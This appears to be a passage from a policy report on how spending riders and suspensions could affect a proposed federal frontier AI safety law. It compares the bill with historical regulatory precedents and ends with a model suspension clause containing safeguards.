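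Under the bill, opting in happens "pursuant to the regulations promulgated by the Under Secretary under section 3". A developer facing a state lawsuit would argue that without regulations nobody can have opted in. The state would reply that section 3 says the Under Secretary "may" write rules on opting in, and that Congress would not have made the states' power depend on optional rules. I think the state has the better argument, but winning might take a year or more of litigation. Riders usually don't affect state enforcement, but under this bill a rider on the federal agency could stop the states too.

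#### Emergency orders continue, with less warning

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce restrict or halt the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed on a new finding. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million, and a person who wilfully violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

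None of this needs regulations, so the Secretary would keep the power. But an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and there would be no licensed IVOs to give that warning. The Secretary would have to rely on developers' reports, tips from the public and the government's own work.

#### Two side effects

The rider would also stop Commerce from narrowing the law. Section 3 lets the Under Secretary raise the size thresholds by regulation but not lower them, and raising them would remove companies from the law's coverage. While the rider lasted, the thresholds would stay where Congress had set them, and more companies would cross them as training budgets grew.

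The bill's preemption of state law would also continue. Under section 9, no state may adopt or enforce a requirement that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. This ban takes effect without any regulation. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objecting to a three-year preemption clause because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The June draft had a three-year limit, but the July bill has no time limit, so his objection applies to it more strongly.

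### A rider on the whole Act

A broader rider might bar every federal department from spending money to carry out or enforce the FRONTIER Act until the study was complete. Developers would still have to publish plans, hire auditors and report on new models, because a spending ban would not repeal those duties. But neither Commerce nor the Justice Department could make them comply, and the bill gives the public no right to sue developers for breaking it.

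The penalties would give developers some reason to comply anyway. If a company ignored a duty for a year, the daily maximum would add up to $365 million for that one violation. Once the rider lapsed, the Justice Department could sue for those days. A company would have to weigh that against the chance that Congress would renew the rider or forgive the violations.

#### Registration could become a trap

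Starting one year after enactment, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a disclosure statement with Commerce and paid a fee. If the rider kept Commerce from accepting the statement or setting the fee, developers could not comply, and the provision, read literally, would require them to stop work. The ban on paying for horse inspections closed slaughterhouses in the same way.

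A court would be unlikely to punish a company for failing to file something the government would not accept, and under the rider no federal lawyer could bring the case. The penalty is only $10,000 a day. Commerce might try to run the registry on the fees alone, but the bill does not expressly authorize it to keep them, and money an agency collects normally goes to the Treasury. Developers would still want an exception for registration, and lobbyists who noticed the problem would have a reason to ask for the narrower rider instead.

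#### Nobody could order an emergency stop

The greatest danger comes from a clause in section 8 that was probably meant to protect developers from arbitrary treatment. The clause makes section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model for presenting an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any action taken outside that section.

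With Commerce unable to spend money on section 8, no part of the federal government could lawfully use that ground. The government would have less power to stop a dangerous model than if Congress had never passed the Act. Officials could still act for other reasons, such as investigating a crime, and a president might claim constitutional authority and defend that claim in court, but these would be poor substitutes during an emergency.

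Another agency's statute would not automatically fill the gap. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has proposed letting the Homeland Security Department order that the most powerful AI systems be slowed down or shut down. If Congress passed both bills, the FRONTIER Act would bar Homeland Security from using that power against an imminent catastrophic risk unless Lieu's bill expressly referred to section 8.

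#### The states would stay blocked

The Act would still preempt state law without federal funding. If California sued a developer for failing to publish a safety plan, the developer could raise section 9 as a defence, and a state judge would have to apply it. A rider on the whole Act would therefore leave the federal duties unenforced while still blocking states from enforcing their own laws in the same areas. The House openly sought a similar result with the 2025 moratorium.

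| Part of the bill | Rider on section 3 regulations | Rider on the whole Act |
|---|---|---|
| IVO assessment of the largest developers | Stops, if no IVO has a licence yet | Stops, if no IVO has a licence yet |
| Published safety plan | Continues, without federal minimum requirements | Still binding, but no federal enforcement |
| Annual audit | Continues | Still binding, but no federal enforcement |
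| Report on each new model | Continues, though uncertain for modified models | Still binding, but no federal enforcement |
| Incident reports to Commerce | Continue if Commerce opens a channel | Uncertain, because Commerce could not open a channel or review reports |
| Registration of large developers | Continues | Uncertain, because developers might be unable to register |
| Penalty suits by the US Attorney General | Continue | Stop |
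| Penalty suits by state attorneys general | Uncertain | Uncertain, and unlikely unless states had already opted in |
| Emergency orders | Continue, without warnings from IVOs | Stop, and no other federal official may act on the same ground |
| Power to raise the size thresholds | Stops | Stops |
| Preemption of state laws | Continues | Continues |

Congress could get much of this result without a rider. Unlike the June draft, the July bill authorises no money for the federal programme, leaving the registration fee as its only income. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the definitions section establishes the new office. If appropriators never gave the office a budget, they would avoid having to defend a vote against AI safety.

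### Trahan's revisions

On November 19, Trahan outlined a new version of the bill. It would set up an Office of AI Security within Commerce, expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Politico reported that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement (summarised in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

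Trahan has so far published only a section-by-section outline, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text by November 29. It is too early to say whether a rider on regulations would stop the new corrective orders, because that depends on whether the full text lets officials issue them directly, as section 8 does, or only under regulations, as section 5 does for licences.

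The change to preemption matters most for this test. The July bill would bar states from going further than the federal rules. Trahan's outline would preempt only state laws that protect people less than the federal bill does, so stronger state laws would still apply if Congress suspended the federal rules.

The floor would still leave a gap, because courts would presumably compare a state law with the federal Act as written, not just with the parts being enforced. If a state required a modest outside review of safety plans, weaker than an IVO's assessment, the federal law would displace it even while a rider kept IVOs from existing, and the state's residents would have neither form of review. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Trahan's text will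 have to settle that, and it would help if it also said what happens when the federal requirement is not being carried out.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

All three states have laws on frontier developers, and Trahan's office lists them as targets of the July bill's preemption clause. Broadband Breakfast gives their main duties:

- **California** requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. It also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. Its definition of a frontier model starts at the same 10²⁶ operations as the federal bill's.
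- **New York** requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.
- **Illinois** will require annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028, the first state to do so.

California's revenue test and the federal spending test would cover different companies. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI and had $100 million in revenue would have to publish a safety plan under the federal bill but not under the California requirement for large developers. The federal bill has no whistleblower protection, but California's would probably survive preemption because section 9 covers what developers disclose, not how they treat employees who speak up.

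The states have nothing like the federal IVO or the federal emergency order. But their laws are harder to suspend from Washington, because a federal rider has no effect on a state agency's budget. An opponent would have to use preemption or persuade each state legislature, as opponents did in Colorado. Bullock criticised Illinois's law for its lack of rulemaking power, but that lack also means nobody can suspend the law by blocking its regulations. New York's oversight office is more exposed, because the state legislature could cut its budget.

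Section 9 could also lead to a dispute over the word "new", since a state could argue that a law it passed before the federal Act imposes no new obligation. The argument is weak, because section 9 also bars states from enforcing such laws and the sponsors' summary names all three of them. It might still keep a state's case in court for a while.

The AI industry may have less reason to fight rules modelled on these laws than most regulated industries have had. Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed. Mine operators and unions helped write the rule that replaced the suspended training rules, and that rule lasted. The comparison is limited because two companies do not represent the whole industry, and Kern did not describe any union playing a comparable role.

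### Does AI change the case for a suspension?

#### A year is a long time

AI capabilities can change a great deal within one fiscal year. METR, a nonprofit research group, estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Using METR's stricter measure, an 80% success rate, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of a little over four months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

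During a one-year rider, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would grow eightfold if it doubles every four months, or about seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days. A study that took a year would describe systems that developers had already replaced.

METR's tasks are mostly software work, and METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, a level the best models had reached by the spring of 2026. Longer tasks also do not translate directly into danger, and nobody has shown that catastrophic risk doubles on the same schedule. The estimates do support the narrower claim that a year's delay in AI safety rules is not comparable to a year's delay in training quarry workers, whose machines changed little from year to year.

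#### Some harms cannot be undone

Harm during a suspension can be irreversible in mining as well as in AI, since miners died during the training suspension. But quarry deaths came a few at a time, so Congress could see the total rising and change its mind. The FRONTIER Act is concerned with single incidents that harm more than 50 people, and Congress might not see a series of smaller losses first.

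A suspension that left model weights poorly protected for six months could have effects for as long as the model remained dangerous, because a thief who copied the weights would keep them whatever Commerce did later. An emergency order would cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them.

The narrower rider would remove less protection than its critics might claim. Developers would still have to describe their security in public plans, and auditors would check that developers followed those plans. The bill would lose its outside judgement of whether the security was good enough, which is also the hardest part of the bill to do well.

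#### Early standards may be wrong

The best argument for a pause is that nobody yet knows how to do an IVO's job reliably. Before licensing one, the Under Secretary must find every element of its plan adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of safety. The Under Secretary might honestly conclude that no applicant qualifies. But under pressure to meet a 180-day deadline, the Under Secretary might license one anyway, and the public would then have a certificate that meant little and an assessor that victims could hardly sue. The bill also asks GAO to report every year on the number of IVOs and their capacity, which suggests that its sponsors are unsure enough assessors will come forward.

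Standards can go out of date as quickly as models do, so the bill requires the Under Secretary to review the rules on safety plans at least once a year and to revoke an IVO's licence if technology makes its methods obsolete. Although the rider is meant to address complaints about outdated rules, it would stop Commerce from issuing revised ones or enforcing the regulation on revocation.

Industry groups also object to the cost of inconsistent state rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel on December 1 that these rules burden small businesses most, Keith reports. In November 2025, the CCIA estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The small-business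 argument fits this bill poorly, since only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years would need an IVO. It applies better to broad state laws such as Colorado's.

#### How long a pause could pay

Because AI changes quickly, a better rule has less time to make up for what the public lost while waiting for it. By the earlier formula, the public needs T × B / g years to recover from a pause of T years, where B is the old rule's yearly value and g is how much the replacement adds to that value. In most industries, it has decades to recover. If AI standards stay useful for only L years before they need rewriting, the pause is worthwhile only when T is less than L × g / B.

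If a standard lasts two years and its replacement is 50% better, the pause has to end within a year for the replacement to make up for the lost protection. If the replacement is 10% better, the pause has to end within about ten weeks, which is less time than an agency normally needs for notice and comment.

When danger is growing, a better replacement rule makes up for the protection lost in a suspension sooner. If a year of protection is worth twice as much next year as it is now, a replacement that is 50% better would make up for a one-year suspension in one year instead of two. That helps the case for a short suspension now, while the stakes are lower. But under the same assumption, the second year of a suspension does twice as much harm as the first, and Congress has a poor record of ending suspensions on time.

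None of this applies if the first rule would do more harm than good. I doubt that requiring published plans and incident reports would, because they cost little compared with what these companies spend and produce information that any later rule would need. The concern is more reasonable for IVO licensing, so there is a much stronger case for pausing only licensing than for suspending the whole Act.

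### Whose agreement would a suspension need?

A rider has to pass both chambers and go to the president. Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections, and Lau and colleagues give them margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January 3, any rider will need Democratic votes to pass. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, but if it had, Republicans could not suspend it by themselves.

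Democrats have little reason to help them. Lieu, who joins the party's House leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that bars states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A Democratic Congress that distrusted the president's Commerce Department would be more likely to forbid the department to delay the rules, as Congress forbade delay of the limit on arsenic in drinking water.

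The president has more reason to want a suspension. In February his staff told Utah's Senate majority leader that they were "categorically opposed" to a state bill with similar duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the state senate. The president could threaten to veto a spending bill unless it suspended the federal rules, and Democrats are about 31 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override him in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Democrats also need four Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster, so a small group of senators could ask for a rider suspending the rules in exchange for their votes to keep the government open.

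The FRONTIER Act would also need his signature or a veto override to become law. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. If the two sides reach a deal, a rider suspending the rules is most likely to come later, in a spending bill, when the public has stopped paying attention and one side wants to reopen the terms.

An administration that opposed the law could stall parts of it without Congress. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, and the bill sets no date for the appointment. If the Secretary left the post empty, nobody could issue the section 3 regulations or license an IVO, and the one-year period for the largest developers to hire one would never begin. Somebody could sue over the missed 180-day deadline, but a judge can usually order an agency only to act, without telling it how, and the case could easily outlast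 the fiscal year. The safety plans and audits would still be due, and the preemption of state laws would still take effect.

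## Which safeguards protect against misuse, and what do they cost?

A legislature misuses a suspension if it keeps the suspension in force after the sponsors' stated reason no longer applies, or if it removes a protection without replacing it. Either can happen without bad faith. Congress kept blocking a rule about the cost of animal disease programmes for three years after the Agriculture Department had withdrawn it, probably because nobody bothered to delete the clause. The ban on enforcing training rules at quarries removed a protection without replacing it. The saccharin moratorium lasted longer than either, but it was not misuse in this sense, because doubts about the proposed ban persisted and shoppers had a warning label.

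Legislators can put some safeguards into the safety law when they first pass it. Others have to go into the suspension itself, often when the rule's supporters can't block it but have enough votes to bargain over its terms. A later legislature can repeal any of these safeguards, but it has to do so openly, and the repeal sometimes burdens the industry that wants the pause.

### Duties that need no regulation

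A duty that the statute itself places on a company stays in force even if the legislature blocks the agency's regulations. Congress added such duties to the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste, in 1984, after years of complaints that EPA was unable or unwilling to write the regulations the law needed. When President Reagan signed the amendments, EPA (1984) noted that they contained "numerous tight deadlines" and many requirements that would take effect automatically.

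Congress has to do much of the agency's work to write such duties. A law journal article, *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, says that many provisions are nearly indistinguishable from the regulations they order EPA to write, down to particular control technologies and permit timetables. If Congress gets a detail wrong, only another statute can correct it, as with the Delaney Clause on food additives.

If Congress leaves the details out, companies may comply by doing very little. California's frontier AI law applies without regulations, but Bullock reports that xAI complies by publishing a cursory account of its risk practices, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a developer could lawfully publish a plan that dismissed the risks as unimportant, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The group wants any federal law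 to let an agency change which developers the law covers and what their plans must contain, because Congress can take years to update a statute.

That flexibility brings back the original problem, since a rider can block whatever Congress leaves to the agency. Congress could sensibly put the basic duty in the statute and leave only the refinements to regulation. The FRONTIER Act does roughly this for safety plans, so those plans would survive a rider on its regulations.

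### Hammer provisions

Some duties have to wait for regulations, but Congress can decide in advance what happens if the agency never issues them. A hammer provision puts a default standard into force if the agency misses its deadline. This addresses the problem in the radon case, where water suppliers faced no consequences when the deadline passed. When the default is strict, companies also have little reason to ask Congress for a rider that stops the agency from writing a milder rule.

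#### The 1984 hazardous waste law

*The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984* required EPA to set treatment standards that would make hazardous wastes less toxic, or less likely to spread, before companies put them in the ground. Congress also specified what would happen at each deadline.

| Deadline | Wastes | Default if EPA had set no standard |
|---|---|---|
| November 1986 | Solvents and dioxins | Ban on land disposal |
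| July 1987 | Wastes on a list drawn from California's rules | Ban on land disposal |
| August 1988 | First third of the remaining wastes | Disposal only at sites that met strict design rules, and only if the producer certified that it had no practical way to treat the waste |
| June 1989 | Second third | The same restriction |
| May 1990 | Everything still without a standard | Ban on land disposal |

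EPA missed the 1988 deadline for some wastes, so the lighter restriction applied to them, but it had standards in place by May 1990. It had achieved very little in the decade before. Disposal companies supplied data that EPA needed, because a ban would have ended their business.

The same law gave EPA six months to set a treatment standard for any waste it listed as hazardous after 1984, but included no default that would apply if the agency failed. According to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*, the agency missed those deadlines, the Environmental Defense Fund sued, and EPA agreed to a court-approved schedule. The comparison with the older wastes is rough because EPA had much more time for those, so the lack of a default does not explain the whole difference.

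Moving quickly created more work for EPA later. Chemical Waste Management, a disposal company, challenged standards from the last batch, and the court ruled that EPA had to require treatment for other hazardous substances the waste might contain. EPA spent much of the 1990s issuing four more rounds of rules to comply with the rulings in the two cases.

#### The 1990 nutrition labelling law

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 gave the FDA 24 months to write rules on nutrition labels and health claims. If the FDA missed the deadline, its proposed rules would become final, which was a milder default than a ban.

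The FDA published most of its proposals in November 1991 and reviewed more than 40,000 comments on them. It had not finished by November 8, 1992, so the law's "hammer" provision made the proposals final that day. The FDA issued replacement rules on January 6, 1993, eight weeks late. In a notice published with them, *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993), it revoked the rules that had taken effect by default and said the hammer had "fully achieved its important purpose" by forcing everyone to settle the issues.

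Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, also concluded from her study of the process that the hammer had pushed the FDA to settle key issues and had strengthened it against both food companies and other parts of the executive branch. Her view is useful because an agency that has just missed a deadline is not the best judge of whether the deadline worked.

For eight weeks, the official rules were drafts that the FDA already knew how to improve. To replace them quickly, the agency revoked them without notice and comment, arguing that a delay might force companies to print labels twice, first for the November rules and then for the final ones. Most of the public scrutiny had come from comments on the original proposals, but a hammer that turns a proposal into law can leave very little time for such scrutiny.

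#### Would one suit an AI law?

Lipton's *Statutory Hammers* (2026) makes the broadest recent case for these provisions and names AI among the subjects on which Congress will be tempted to leave hard decisions to agencies. It compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law.

Congress wrote strict tests of whether mortgage borrowers could repay, which would apply automatically if the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had not issued rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders sent the bureau data, won looser fee limits on small loans, and did not sue. Congress also told the Federal Reserve to keep the fees that shops pay on debit card purchases "reasonable and proportional" to costs, but set no figure. The Fed proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction and settled on 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price. Merchants sued twice, and a court struck down the rule in 2025,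 a decision now under appeal.

Lipton argues that without a default, an industry loses nothing by suing, because if it wins, there is no rule. Two examples cannot establish this, and mortgage lenders had little political support after the 2008 crisis. Lipton acknowledges that hammers can pull staff from other work and that Congress finds it hard to agree on a default. In *Agency Delay*, Hickey (2018) treats penalties for missed deadlines as an option for cases where timing matters most.

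Sylvester (2024) would rather have courts enforce ordinary deadlines. The agency would still write the rule, and Congress would not risk putting a crude one into force. But somebody has to sue first, and a court-approved schedule can run for years, as it did with the newly listed wastes.

When a deadline is missed, the result depends on which side the default favours. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that a federal centre should evaluate frontier models before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that a developer could release its model anyway if the centre did not finish in time. Under that default, a legislature could weaken the evaluation just by underfunding the centre.

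Lipton does not draft a hammer for AI, so the following is inferred from his argument. Congress could provide that if the Commerce Department licenses no assessors within, say, 18 months, the largest developers must hire an unlicensed one who meets basic tests of independence and expertise. A ban on releasing new models until licences existed would put more pressure on the department to issue them, but it would punish developers for the government's delay, and Congress would probably suspend it just before it took effect. A default that named particular safety tests could lock in tests that become outdated as models change.

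### Emergency powers

If a statute itself lets a regulator act against immediate danger, the regulator keeps that power when a legislature blocks its regulations. While Congress blocked the quarry training rules, inspectors could still use another section of the Mine Act to order miners out of an area that posed an imminent danger. That power did not protect a miner whose lack of training led to an accident with no visible warning, so an emergency power is a poor replacement for ordinary precautions.

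Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a federal AI law needs emergency powers because standard-setting and disclosure may be too slow. It notes that California's law does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. Khan reports that Anthropic has gone further and proposed letting the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would also not require regulations.

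Officials improvise when they lack a suitable statute. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic was not confident it could block only foreign nationals, so it withdrew the model from all customers. Bullock considers the order's legal basis questionable and notes that Anthropic received no due process.

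An official could still misuse an emergency power written in advance by targeting a company the administration dislikes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that officials could use unfounded safety claims this way and sees independent auditors as a partial check. Time limits, written findings and quick access to a court would also help. The statute also has to define the danger clearly, because no regulation will be available to do it. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government had not settled which incidents were serious enough to report.

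### Enforcement by states and private parties

A rider restricting a federal agency matters less if someone else can enforce the same duty. Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, as the Cato Institute describes it, an independent verification organization that suspected a violation could report it to the US Attorney General or a state attorney general. A state without staff able to evaluate a frontier model could therefore start from an expert's findings.

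But state enforcement is no protection if a federal law overrides the state's law before the federal rules work. Khan calls this the main hazard in OpenAI's proposal, because Congress could enact preemption immediately but evaluation methods and assessors would take years to develop.

Congress avoided much of this problem in the 1990 labelling law. Under one provision, reproduced in the National Academies' *Food Labeling* (1992), if the FDA missed its deadline for revising certain federal rules, its proposed revisions became final and displaced state rules on the same points, so states lost those rules only when a federal one existed. Congress could copy this for AI and also restore state law whenever it suspended the federal rule. The second step is an inference from Khan, who identifies the gap but does not propose this remedy. Developers would face more uncertainty, because state laws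 might apply again at short notice and they would have to be ready to comply.

Under Proposition 65, a 1986 California ballot measure, businesses must warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state has listed as causing cancer or reproductive harm, unless the exposure is low enough. Anyone may sue over a missing warning and keep a quarter of the civil penalty. Companies therefore want the state to set safe levels they can rely on, and within about a decade the state had set nearly 300 without a legal challenge. Critics consider the law too harsh, few states have imitated it, and many businesses post warnings just to avoid a lawsuit.

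The idea of allowing private suits over AI safety plans is also inferred from other fields. Such suits would keep the duties enforceable during a federal spending ban, but rivals and opportunistic lawyers could bring them too, and courts might interpret a vague safety duty differently. OpenAI's proposal supports liability for severe harms, but only as a general principle, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late to enforce precautions.

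### Independent funding

A limitation rider works because most agencies depend on annual spending laws. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it let the bureau take its money from the Federal Reserve. The director requests what is "reasonably necessary", up to a legal cap, and the appropriations committees cannot review those funds. A rider on money "in this Act" would therefore not restrict the bureau's budget.

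A trade group for payday lenders challenged this funding arrangement after the bureau restricted how often lenders could try to withdraw money from a borrower's account. An appeals court agreed that the funding was unconstitutional. Lipton recounts that mortgage trade groups, though not natural allies of the bureau, warned the Supreme Court of "catastrophic consequences" if the bureau's mortgage rules were struck down. In May 2024 the Court upheld the funding by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America*. Justice Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only be a law that authorises spending from an identified source for stated purposes, so it does not have to be annual.

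Congress kept other ways of controlling the bureau. In 2017 it used a disapproval resolution to cancel the bureau's rule on arbitration clauses, and in July 2025 it cut the funding cap by nearly half. A hostile president can restrict the bureau's money more simply, through its director. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that he needed no money for the next quarter. Independent funding protected the bureau from appropriators, but it still depended on the director requesting the money.

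Funding a regulator without budget votes also weakens democratic control, as the dissenters objected in 2024. Justice Alito argued that the Court had allowed an agency to finance its own agenda without supervision by Congress. Voters who dislike a regulator's decisions have fewer ways to correct them if Congress never votes on its budget.

The idea of funding an AI regulator this way is an inference from the bureau's history. The FRONTIER Act's registration fee could provide part of the money, but Congress would have to authorise the Commerce Department to keep it. Five frontier laboratories, Khan's rough count, could afford to split the $100 million a year that the June draft authorised, at $20 million each. But a regulator that depended on five companies for its money might hesitate to order one of them to stop.

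### Limits on the suspension itself

A legislature that has decided to suspend a rule can still limit the damage by how it writes the suspension.

#### A narrow target

In December 2000, Congress used a spending law to bar the Interior Department from issuing or enforcing, until July 31, 2001, any final rule that reduced snowmobile use in national parks below current levels during that winter or the next. The department could still regulate later winters. In January 2001, it published its rule without the parts that conflicted with the ban, as Copeland describes. The narrow clause did not prevent the department from setting a policy, but a change of president and several court rulings kept the dispute going until 2007.

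A narrow suspension guards against losing a whole programme over a complaint about one requirement. It is harder to write, because the drafter has to know which parts of a rule depend on each other, and the remaining duties may make little sense to a company on their own. Bullock has asked Congress to preempt state AI laws issue by issue. Applying that approach to suspending a federal AI rule is an inference from his argument.

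#### A long-stop date

A long-stop date guards against the risk that the condition for ending a suspension is never met. The best precedent followed the 1990 labelling law. In 1992 Congress kept the FDA from applying the new rules to dietary supplements until December 15, 1993. Under a "hammer" provision, the FDA's June proposals would become final if it had not issued final rules by December 31. The Tan Sheet, a trade newsletter, reported that an FDA official had given an assurance that the agency "fully intends" to meet the deadline. The final rules appeared in the Federal Register on January 4, 1994.

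The suspension therefore ended roughly on schedule. But requiring opponents to win a new vote does not always stop them. In October 1994, after an energetic industry campaign, Congress passed a broader law that loosened the FDA's control over supplements.

Europe has already written this safeguard into its AI law by giving the postponed high-risk duties fixed start dates. The drawback is that a date may come before companies have the technical standards they need. A legislature also has to choose the right provisions to put a date on. The Cato Institute criticises the June draft of the American bill because most of its federal machinery would expire after three years.

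#### An interim standard

When a legislature suspends a new version of a rule, it can keep the old one in force. According to Copeland, Congress used its fiscal 2004 spending law to tell the Labor Department to propose a new rule on coal dust, which causes black lung disease. The proposal had to use monitors that miners wear, and the department could issue it only after a demonstration showed that the monitors worked. The existing dust limit protected miners in the meantime. But an adequate interim standard reduces the pressure to finish a better one, and the department did not publish the proposal until 2010 or the final rule until 2014.

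It can also make companies pay twice, once to comply with the interim rule and again to comply with its replacement. The FDA feared this would happen with the printing of labels. The interim rule should therefore require mainly things companies already do.

Frontier AI has no older federal rule to serve as an interim standard during a suspension. Khan says Congress could set up transparency requirements most quickly, because the laboratories have published safety frameworks and California's law lists what they should cover. She offers these as a starting point for a permanent federal law, and using them as an interim standard is an inference. Congress would also have to forbid developers to weaken their frameworks during the suspension, because otherwise they could lower the interim standard themselves.

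#### A study with a deadline

After the Labor Department proposed the coal dust rule, Congress barred the department from spending money to implement it until GAO had examined the evidence. The law gave GAO about eight months. GAO finished in August 2012 and concluded that the research supported a lower limit. The suspension could end promptly because GAO had nothing to gain from delay and was able to answer the question it was given.

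A finding does not bind anyone, though. In September 2001 the National Academy of Sciences reported that even very low levels of arsenic in drinking water were associated with more cancer, and in October EPA announced that it would keep the stricter limit. In December, according to Copeland, the White House budget office still listed removing or revising the limit as a "high priority."

A study of AI rules needs an especially narrow question. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much an AI system contributes to building its successor, so a study required to quantify those risks might never finish. The study could instead test whether several assessors reach the same judgement about the same safety plan. Including such a study in an AI suspension is also this report's inference, although the FRONTIER Act already calls for yearly GAO reports on assessors.

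#### An exception for imminent danger

Congress has long included such an exception in one of OSHA's riders. That rider bars routine inspections of small employers in low-hazard industries but lets OSHA respond to imminent dangers, health hazards, workers' complaints and fatal accidents. The rider for small farms has no such exceptions, so OSHA generally cannot investigate even a death on an exempt farm.

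An exception for imminent danger gives the industry less certainty, because an inspector may interpret "imminent" generously. If the legislature writes the exception too broadly, the suspension has no effect, and if it writes it too narrowly, officials will wait too long to act. The exception is useful only if officials hear about the danger, so an AI suspension should leave incident reporting in force. Advocates have asked for emergency powers in AI laws, but the idea of including them as an exception to a suspension is this report's inference.

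#### A separate recorded vote

Supporters of a suspension often put it in a spending bill because it could not pass alone. Copeland found that several restrictions in spending laws had also been introduced as separate bills, which had not advanced. He quotes the legal scholar Richard Lazarus, who observed that both parties use riders and condemn each other for it. A separate vote would at least show voters which legislators supported the pause. When the Senate voted on the AI moratorium by itself in 2025, only one senator voted to keep it.

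A chamber can require such a vote through its own rules, but it can waive those rules when it wants to. The requirement might also stop a good suspension and leave a bad rule in force. The Senate gives little time to small bills, and one objection can block a quick vote, as it did for the chemical security programme. No AI bill covered here contains this requirement, so applying it to AI is an inference.

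### A model clause

The clause below combines these safeguards for a hypothetical federal rule, the "assessment rule", that would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed assessors to judge their safety plans. The clause belongs in a separate bill.

> (a) For 12 months after this Act becomes law, the Secretary may not penalise a developer for violating the assessment rule if the developer complies with subsection (b). This section suspends no other duty.
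>
> (b) During the suspension, the developer shall follow the version of its safety plan that was public on the day this bill was introduced, shall not weaken that plan, and shall publish an independent auditor's report on its compliance every six months.
>
> (c) The Secretary shall propose a replacement rule within 150 days and issue a final rule within 330 days, and may use any available funds to do so.
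>
> (d) Within 180 days, the Government Accountability Office shall publish a report on whether different assessors reach consistent judgements under the assessment rule. A late report does not extend the suspension.
>
> (e) This section does not limit any duty to report safety incidents or any official's power to act against an imminent catastrophic risk.
>
> (f) During the suspension, federal law does not displace state requirements for outside assessment of frontier models.
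>
> (g) The suspension ends when the replacement rule takes effect or after 12 months, whichever is earlier. If no replacement is in effect by then, the assessment rule applies again in full.
>
> (h) A later law extends this suspension only if it names this section. Neither chamber may consider an extension in a spending bill unless it first waives this subsection by recorded vote.

Subsection (a) pauses the assessment rule only for developers that follow the interim standard. Developers that don't face penalties under that rule, so Congress does not need to create new fines. The second sentence keeps safety plans, incident reports and model reports in force.

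The interim standard in (b) uses documents that developers already have. It refers to the day the bill was introduced because a developer could otherwise weaken its plan while Congress was debating. Its weakness is that a company with a poor plan only has to follow that plan. Congress could set minimum contents for the plans, at the risk of a long argument over what they should be.

Subsection (c) keeps the legislature from demanding a new rule while also forbidding the agency to write it. The timetable leaves 180 days between the proposed and final rules, and the study in (d) should arrive in time for commenters to use it. GAO took longer on coal dust, but the study's narrow question is meant to make the faster schedule possible. If GAO is late, the Secretary has to decide without its report.

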